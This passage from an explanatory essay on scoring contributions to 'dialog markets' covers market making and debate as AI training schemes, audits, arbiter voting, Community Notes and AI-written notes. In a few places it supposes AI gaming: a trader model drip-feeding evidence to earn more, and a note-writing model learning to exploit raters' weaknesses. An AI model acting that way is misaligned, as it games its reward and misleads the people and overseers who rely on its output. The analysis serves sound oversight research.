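A probability can also leave out what other people most need to know. Suppose the woman's vision has become blurred, and dry eyes, a cataract and a wrong prescription are equally likely causes. One doctor has ruled out dry eyes and another has ruled out a cataract, so each gives the wrong prescription a 50% chance. If they exchange only this number, each may assume that the other did the same test and stay at 50%. They would be certain that the prescription was the cause if they also told each other what they had ruled out.

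*Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) uses an abstract version of this example to argue that a market on an open scientific question needs a chat. In the proposed design, everyone starts with the same amount of play money and can post evidence while trading. The market closes after a set period without trades. A random draw then settles the bets, using the final price as the probability, so a final price of 80% gives "true" an 80% chance of winning. The organizers can give real rewards in proportion to each person's final play money.

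Suppose shares in a claim cost 50 cents and a surgeon has unpublished results that support it. She buys shares and posts the results. If other traders decide the claim is 80% likely to be true and trade at that price, each share will be worth 80 cents on average. She profits by revealing her evidence, which is what a dialog market is meant to pay for. If she says nothing, other traders will push the price back to 50 cents and she will earn nothing on average.

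Some experimental evidence supports the chat. Osipov and Osipov cite an earlier study in which traders tried to work out the order in which three genes activate each other. When traders had private clues and could share them only through prices, the market failed to combine the clues in half the cases. When all the clues were public, the price matched the correct probability every time. Osipov and Osipov report no experiment on the random draw.

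The draw does not depend on whether the claim is true. The organizers ask people to trade as if the truth would settle the market, and each trader has a reason to do so if they expect everyone else to. But a large group that expects the price to fall to 10% can profit by selling, regardless of the evidence. Osipov and Osipov expect such coordination to become harder as more people join. They also note that outsiders can compare the final price with the evidence in the chat. That comparison would be a verdict if it affected anyone's payment.

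Their proof also assumes that experts can prove what they know and that unproven claims don't influence anyone. A surgeon with a spreadsheet of results fits these assumptions better than a career coach with a strong impression of a client.

### Predicting where a person's opinion will settle

AI safety researchers have proposed a related way to train models, called market making. One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will believe after hearing the arguments. Another, the trader, earns a reward for changing that prediction.

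Suppose the market maker gives a 50% chance that the woman will decide surgery is worth the risk. The trader cites a study with a high complication rate, and the prediction falls to 30%. The trader adds that the surgeons in the study used an older method, and the prediction rises to 40%. After several rounds, the woman reads all the arguments and gives her own opinion, and the developers score the market maker against it. A good market maker learns not to react to an argument that the woman will later see refuted. If no argument can change its prediction, the prediction should match what she would believe after hearing everything.

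The developers then keep only the market maker and ask it new questions. It answers them without a verdict, but it was trained on people's final opinions, so if a false argument still persuades people after they have read every reply, the market maker will learn to predict the false belief. The trader must also optimize only the payoff from its next move. Otherwise it may release evidence in small pieces to earn more.

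One critic argued that market making can answer only questions in NP, whereas debate can in theory reach PSPACE. A debate judge only has to check the last disputed step, but the person in market making has to reach the right answer from all the arguments they read. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,000 numbers, and each argument can add only two. A debate can find a wrong addition in about ten steps by repeatedly halving the list, while market making needs about a thousand arguments.

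A defender of the idea replied that the trader could cite the market maker's own predictions. If the market maker predicts the sum of each half of the list, the person only has to add two numbers. The total is right if each half is right, and each half is right if its own halves are right, and so on down to single numbers. In theory, this extends market making to every question that a computer can settle.

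But the person then has to trust predictions they can't check, from a model that is still learning. In the critic's example, the model justifies "8 − 5 = 2" by its prediction that 2 + 5 is 8, and justifies that by its prediction that 8 − 5 is 2. Anyone would notice a circle this small, but a longer one could be hard to see. Advice about surgery also often lacks the obvious smaller cases that arithmetic can build on. The critic also doubted that training would settle on the truth, because a trader earns nothing once the market maker always gives the right answer. The trader might earn more by choosing arguments at random, so that the market maker can't predict what the person will have read.

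*From Competition to Coordination* tested a simplified version with 16 language models on questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model acted as market maker, giving a judgment and a probability, and as trader, writing an argument meant to change that probability as much as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and last judgments.

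The seven models in the Qwen family gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the set of questions. The average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7 for the five GPT models, and from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 5 for the four Llama models. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Medium-sized models tended to gain most, perhaps because they could follow the arguments and still had mistakes to correct.

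This is weak evidence for the original idea. No person gave a final opinion, and the researchers assigned the two roles through instructions instead of training the models with rewards. They measured the gain against a single first answer, so some of it may have come from giving a model another chance to think. The study also reports up to 8% higher accuracy than debate, but one model argued both sides in good faith, so the result can't show how well either method works against deception.

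### A few real checks may work better

Where a verdict is possible but takes a lot of work, a designer can check some reports and score the rest against each other. Gao and colleagues found that this combination can require more checks than a scheme with no peer scoring.

Gao and colleagues start from the fact that people can coordinate on things that are easy to see. Students who grade each other's essays can notice length and grammar without following the argument. If everyone grades by length, the grades will vary from essay to essay, but the graders will agree perfectly on each one. A payment rule based only on the reports can't distinguish this from careful grading unless the designer knows in advance how careful grades should be distributed. Gao and colleagues proved that no such general rule can guarantee that honest grading is the most rewarding outcome for everyone.

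In their alternative, a trusted evaluator checks each report with probability p, and the system pays a constant amount for unchecked reports. Suppose careful reading takes effort that a reader values at $1, and earns $10 more than guessing if the report is checked. Reading is worthwhile if 10p is at least 1, so the designer has to have at least 10% of reports checked, whatever other readers do.

Now suppose the designer adds a $2 reward for matching another reader on unchecked reports. If everybody judges notes by length, they always match. A reader who starts reading carefully might match the others only half the time, and so lose $1 on average when her report isn't checked. She will switch only if 10p is at least 1 + (1 − p), so the designer has to check about 18% of reports.

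The designer could settle for making honesty more profitable only if everyone switched to it together. If careful readers match each other 80% of the time, this requires checking about 13% of reports, which is still more than the simple scheme needs. Gao and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every general peer prediction scheme they knew of also needs more checks than the simple scheme. They also mention an earlier study in which the simple scheme worked well in a large class over three years.

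They assume that only the checks are costly. That assumption fits grades and online points better than money, since in a dialog market the constant payments would come out of the asker's pledge. The result also doesn't cover questions that a trusted evaluator can't judge. But for notes on eye surgery, occasional audits by an ophthalmologist seem a safer basis for payment than agreement between readers.

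### Votes by people who hold a stake

Some prediction markets run on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers with no central operator, and have no designer to decide the outcome. In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) studied such markets, in which a group of arbiters reports the outcome. The arbiters may also have bet on it.

In one design, each share pays, in dollars, the fraction of arbiters who report "yes". With ten arbiters, a single report changes the value of a share by 10 cents, whereas under majority rule a deciding report could change it by a dollar. The market uses trading fees to pay arbiters whose reports match, and it pays more when they match on the less expected answer.

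Suppose an arbiter owns 100 shares that pay out on "yes" but sees evidence for "no". Lying would add $10 to the value of his shares. If the arbiters judge the question no better than Nora and Omar find errors, offsetting that gain requires paying $58 for matching on "yes" and $22 for matching on "no". Ten honest arbiters would then receive about $196 in total. Clearer questions cost less because arbiters can be more confident of matching.

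Freeman and colleagues assume that the market can verify that the arbiters are different people and can limit how much each one bets. They also recommend assigning arbiters after trading closes, so that nobody can buy shares in a market they know they will judge.

A vote by token holders lacks much of this protection. Each digital token counts as one vote, so opening fake accounts doesn't help, but anyone can buy more votes. Suppose the holders of a million tokens usually vote and a token costs $2. If buying didn't raise the price, a bettor could outvote all of them for a little over $2 million, then recover much of the money by selling the tokens. Fewer tokens may be enough, since someone with a quarter of the votes needs just over a third of the rest for a majority. If the system also pays voters for being on the winning side, an honest voter who expects a large holder to win has a reason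 to vote the same way.

The 2026 dispute over the word "Donk" in a recording went to an oracle that used cryptocurrency and voting. The case shows that even an easy question can leave bettors suspicious of the result, although their accusations of gaming don't prove that the ruling was wrong or that voters had bet on it. When voting power depends on wealth and voters can bet in secret, losing bettors can't tell whether the majority listened to the recording or protected its own money. Judging a medical note would be harder, and voters would have even more reason to follow the largest holder of the cryptocurrency.

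### Questions that suit these schemes

Scoring reports against each other works best when many people have seen the same thing independently. They also need similar starting beliefs, no outside stake in the answer and no easy way to coordinate. The payments have to cover the effort of looking.

A single note in a dialog market rarely meets these conditions, because it has few readers and they all see the same text and upvotes. An expert who notices something the others will miss is in the same position as the player who recognizes the Iberian lynx. Questions about the asker's own preferences are also unsuitable, because other people have no independent evidence about, for example, how much she dislikes wearing glasses.

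Reports of personal experience are more promising. Lehmann's example is a drug trial in which participants report their side effects. Similarly, a contributor to the surgery dialog could ask 200 former patients whether they see halos at night and how many of the others they expect to say yes. Nobody can check each answer, but the patients had their operations separately and probably don't know one another. The market would still have to confirm that they were real patients, and might compare a few of their answers with clinic records.

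## Combining the sources

Checking patients' reports against clinic records uses one source of judgment to test another. A working dialog market would probably mix all four sources, because each has gaps that another can fill. But the sources rely on one another, so a price that seems to combine hundreds of opinions may depend on only one.

Suppose the app shows the woman with the glasses that shares in the claim "Night drivers regret this operation more often than other patients" cost 80 cents. If the market audits the claim, an optometrist will settle the bets, so the price is the bettors' estimate of the chance that the optometrist will uphold it. The optometrist has this job because Ann, an ophthalmologist, trusts her judgment, and Ann's trust counts because the designer chose Ann as a seed. The optometrist's authority therefore rests on the designer's opinion of Ann, and if that opinion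 is wrong, the bettors may be accurately predicting a poor judge's decision.

Even with more bets, the market would still need that opinion. The designer could open a second market on whether a hospital panel would overrule the optometrist, and its price would be a useful warning. But somebody has to choose the panel, and the panel has to rule on some claims, or the second market's bettors have nothing to predict. In Christiano's wagers, Alice and Bob can also bet on the smaller disputes inside their argument, but their odds are informative only because Judy may decide to listen. Self-resolving markets don't use a verdict, so nothing corrects a mistake that all the participants share.

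Sources can also depend on each other in a circle. Bettors might predict how the woman will rate a note. If she sees a high price before she rates it, she may take the price as a sign that the note is good and rate it highly, and the bettors who pushed the price up will profit. Hiding prices until she has rated the note would prevent this.

### How much weight each source deserves

A designer can treat each source as a noisy signal of the deep verdict and measure how good it is. After each deep evaluation, the system compares the verdict with each source's earlier judgment. The designer can then use the record of these comparisons to decide how much weight to give each source, which is a form of calibration.

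Suppose the market has audited 40 claims about eye care. The optometrist agreed with the deep verdict on 32 of them (80%), and askers agreed with it on 26 (65%). The optometrist and the asker both approve a new claim that had seemed as likely to be true as false. If each source errs equally often on true and false claims, the optometrist is four times as likely to approve a true claim as a false one (0.8/0.2), and the asker is about 1.86 times as likely (0.65/0.35). If their mistakes are also independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios, so even odds become about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. If the asker had rejected the claim, the odds would be about 2.2 to 1 (4/1.86), a probability of 0.68.

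Forty audits are too few to estimate these numbers precisely. An optometrist who was right 32 times out of 40 might have a true accuracy anywhere from about 65% to 90%. If the market audits 5% of claims, it needs 800 claims about eye care to produce 40 audits. Her record on eye care is also a poor guide to her judgment of mortgages. While her record on a topic is short, the designer can supplement it with her record on other topics. Suppose she is right 70% of the time across all topics, and the designer counts this as 20 cases. If she then judges three out of three mortgage claims correctly, her estimated accuracy on mortgages is (14 + 3)/23, or 74%, instead of 100%.

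A single accuracy figure can also obscure which kind of mistake a judge makes. Suppose a judge approves 95% of true claims but also 65% of false ones. Her approval raises a probability of 50% only to 59%, while her rejection lowers it to 12.5%. The system should therefore record separately how often she approves false claims and how often she rejects true ones, and give her rejections more weight than her approvals.

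All of this measures agreement with the deep evaluator. If the ophthalmologist consistently underrates a risk, a source that underrates it too will look accurate.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Most notes never receive an audit, but several judges may still have given an opinion on them. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the judges' error rates and the right answers together. In one of their examples, anesthetists had rated the same patients' fitness for an anesthetic.

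In the Dawid-Skene model, each question has a hidden true answer, and p_k is the share of questions whose true answer is k. Each judge i has a table of probabilities π_i(k, a), the chance of answering a when the truth is k. If the judges' mistakes are independent once the truth is fixed, then

P(truth is k, given the answers) ∝ p_k × π₁(k, a₁) × π₂(k, a₂) × …

where a₁ is the first judge's answer, a₂ the second's, and so on. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the computer scales the results to add up to 1.

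The calculation starts with a guess, such as the majority opinion on each question. It treats the guess as the truth and works out each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct, which gives more weight to the judges who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. Where the market has an audit, the calculation can use the deep verdict as the known answer.

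A dialog market can measure its judges' accuracy without an answer key by using how often the judges agree with each other. For example, an optometrist might be right 80% of the time, an asker 65% and a language model 70%. The optometrist and the asker agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of cases. The optometrist and the model agree in 62%, and the asker and the model in 56%.

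If a judge's edge is defined as twice the accuracy minus 1, the three edges are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. For each pair of judges, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their edges, which gives 0.18, 0.24 and 0.12. A designer who knows only the agreement rates can therefore calculate the optometrist's edge as √(0.18 × 0.24/0.12) = 0.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. But the agreement rates would be the same if each judge were wrong as often as these three are right, so the designer has to assume that judges are usually right more than half the time, or audit a few claims to check.

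The assumption of independence is much more dangerous. If a second copy of the language model replaces the asker and always gives the same answer as the first, the copies agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with the optometrist in 62% of cases. The same formula then gives accuracies of 100% for the copies and 62% for the optometrist, when their real accuracies are 70% and 80%. A few dozen audits would expose the error, since the ophthalmologist would overrule the copies on about three claims in ten.

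### When judges make the same mistake

People can share mistakes without being copies of each other. In the earlier example, the optometrist is right 80% of the time and the asker 65%. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 52% of cases and both are wrong in 7%, so a verdict they agree on is right 52/59 of the time, or 88%.

Suppose instead that the optometrist and the asker are each as accurate as before, but often read the same misleading article about night vision, so that both are wrong in 15% of cases. Both are then right in 60% of cases, so when they agree, they are right 60/75 of the time, or 80%. The optometrist alone is right that often, so the asker's agreement doesn't make the verdict more reliable. If the asker were wrong every time the optometrist was, a verdict they agreed on would be right only 76% of the time.

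A debate can cause this kind of overlap because every judge who reads it sees the same arguments. The system can reduce the overlap by collecting some opinions before the judges see the debate or each other's verdicts. It should also count how often two sources are wrong together. In 40 audits, though, the difference between 7% and 15% is about three cases versus six, which could easily be chance.

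Language models make the problem more pressing, but the evidence on how often they make the same mistakes when judging is still indirect. Using different models seems to help, since in the panels that Carro and colleagues ran, a lone right answer held up better than a lone wrong one only when the models were different.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) studied five models released in 2023 and 2024 on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models often called a question debatable when they answered it directly, but declared far fewer ties when they judged between two arguments. In debates, the rate of ties depended far more on the judge than on the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever models were debating.

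This suggests that a model has stable habits as a judge, which better debaters may not change. It doesn't show that different models favor the same side, and questions without a right answer can't reveal shared errors. But Radharapu and colleagues describe some common habits, such as answering "no" when scientific evidence is mixed. If five models judged a question about a disputed complication rate, the market might be counting one such habit five times. Its designer would have to look for shared mistakes in the market's own audits.

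### Agreement across viewpoints on Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest working system that tries to account for shared bias. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the rating model. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that person u gives to note n as

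μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's, f_n, so it is positive when the two match. The computer infers all these numbers from the pattern of ratings, so nobody has to state a viewpoint. In practice, the viewpoint term follows the left-right political divide. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

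Suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for every rater, and raters have a viewpoint of either −0.8 or 0.8. Both groups give the first note an average of 0.8, which fits a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of zero. The second note gets 1.0 from one group and 0.2 from the other, which fits a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of −0.5. If 90 of the second note's 100 raters come from the group that likes it, its average rating is 0.92, well above the first note's 0.8. X would still publish only the first. (The real calculation also pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings.)

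Agreement across viewpoints is useful because people on opposite sides are less likely to share a bias, so their mistakes are more independent. Two people on the same side may have read the same article, in which case the second person's judgment adds little. Opposite sides can still share a misconception, and requiring them to agree can hide a true note because one side dislikes it.

There is fairly good evidence that the published notes are useful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite three studies in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, another that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and the third that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Miller and most of the coauthors work on Community Notes, but outside researchers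 carried out these studies.

The main weakness is that most notes never appear. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X published 8.3% of submitted notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. X was right not to publish some of the rest, but Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes submitted never displayed one.

They also ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater judged every note, the algorithm held back only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as on the real site, it held back more than 40% of them, even though every rater was honest. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

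Dishonest raters did even more damage. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down the notes they thought helpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X's filter removes raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but there were enough dishonest raters to change that outcome. The filter is also circular, because it compares raters with a consensus they help create. The raters were simulated, with one run for each combination of settings, so the real threshold may differ. A dialog market could protect itself by also comparing raters' judgments with audited verdicts.

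### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rated them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025 under that rule. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

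Raters have modestly preferred these notes to human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of comparisons were ties, the AI note won 15.8% and the human note won 13.2%.

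X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's study. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes often arrived later and collected fewer ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* seems to show the opposite, reporting that X published 18.0% of all AI notes and 8.9% of all human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But people also write notes on many posts that AI writers never cover. X published human notes at twice the rate in Li and Bakker's study as in the wider count, so much of the gap in the wider count may come from differences in which posts the notes cover.

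Raters marked AI notes "not needed" in 37% of the ratings that found some fault, compared with 26% for human notes on the same posts. Some of these AI notes had corrected a joke as if it were a factual claim. The nearest equivalent in a dialog market is an accurate answer to a question the asker never had.

People still decide which notes X publishes, but programs now influence which notes people judge. Miller and colleagues describe X's own AI writer, which produced 52% of published notes in June 2026 while using 22% of the ratings. One program predicts which posts are worth a note, others reject weak drafts, and another deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This filtering is much like Ought's reward prediction, and it saves volunteers' time. But one of the writing models learned from what people had found helpful, so it could learn to exploit raters'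 weaknesses. If it did, the same flaw could appear in a large share of the notes. The June figures measure approval, so detecting such a flaw would require a separate audit of accuracy. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer format in which a model drafts a note when someone flags a post, and contributors rate the draft.

A dialog market could borrow the viewpoint term to handle disputes between professions, so that approval from both surgeons and doctors who don't operate would count for more than approval from surgeons alone. But a note on X needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and few $2 notes in a dialog market will attract ten qualified readers.

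### Choosing whose judgment to predict

Community Notes estimates people's viewpoints to remove their effect. That makes sense when a single note has to serve everyone, but the woman with the glasses may want the opinion of people like her.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the differences between raters visible. As *Venire* explains, a program learns to predict each rater's judgment of an item instead of the average judgment, and the person using the system chooses whose predicted opinions count. Suppose the program predicts that 80% of former patients who drive at night would find a note useful, but only 40% of those who don't. A jury drawn equally from both groups gives 60%. The woman drives at night, so she could ask for a jury of night drivers and get 80%. Christiano's virtual moderation also predicts a named person's judgment, but it has only one moderator.

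Someone also has to judge who should be on the jury. A contributor would pick the people most likely to approve, so the asker or the designer should choose the jury before seeing the predictions.

The system in *Venire* also predicts each moderator's decision, and it sends a case to a panel when the predictions differ enough. Earlier audits had found that moderators on the same team disagreed on up to 23% of comments. On a large public set of comments rated for toxicity, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, in which people applied a real rule from a Reddit forum, getting this close took sending 60% of cases. The savings therefore depend on how predictable the disagreements are. If all the moderators share a mistake, the system would predict agreement and leave the case to one person, so only a random audit could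 catch the mistake.

### Matching the judge to the question

No fixed set of weights will suit every question in a dialog. The table gives reasonable starting weights, which a designer should revise as audits accumulate.

| Kind of question | Rely on | Check with | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | The designer's evaluator, on a random sample | Bettors | A plausible error survives a hurried check |
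| Personal advice | The asker, after she has tried it | Participants trusted on the topic | Flattery, or a rating given too soon |
| Specialist dispute | Trusted participants from rival camps | An outside evaluator chosen by the designer | Shared training or financial interests |
| Value question | The asker | Trusted participants who chose differently | A judge imposes other values |
| Question never settled | Trusted participants who give their reasons | Independent reports scored against each other | People mistake agreement for truth |

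Anyone with the right training can check whether a trial reported a 2% complication rate, so the judge mainly needs time and a reason to be careful, and the designer can pay for both. Bettors can cover the claims that nobody audits and draw attention to suspicious ones. But if the evaluator is always in a hurry, bettors will learn to bet that she will miss errors.

When someone asks for personal advice, such as how to raise a problem with a manager, she finds out things that nobody else can observe, so she should rate the advice after trying it. Trusted participants can look for advice that pleased her because it left something out, and recursive inspection would let them supply the missing fact before she pays.

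Surgeons and optometrists may disagree about whether a published complication rate applies to night drivers. The asker can't easily follow that dispute, and bettors would only be predicting someone else's ruling. Specialists can follow it, but those on the same side may have had the same teachers or earn their living from the same operation. A verdict that both sides accept is therefore more trustworthy than one from a single side. The outside evaluator should have no ties to either side, or her agreement will add little.

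The risk the woman should accept to be rid of her glasses depends on her own values, so her answer should decide the payment. People who had the operation or decided against it can point out consequences she has overlooked, but they shouldn't outvote her. A language model would be a risky substitute for her, because the models in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* readily took sides when they acted as judges. If a decision affects many people, a jury with a published list of members would at least show whose values settled it.

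Nobody will ever learn whether the asker would have been happier with the choice she didn't make. As Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, prediction markets suit claims whose truth will come out at a fixed time, and this claim has no such date. Trusted participants can give reasons that others can examine. Reports from former patients who don't know each other can then show whether the experts' view fits experience outside their own circle. Even if everyone agrees, they may have relied on the same bad study, so the market should keep payments for such answers small. It should also show the asker any disagreement along with the verdict.
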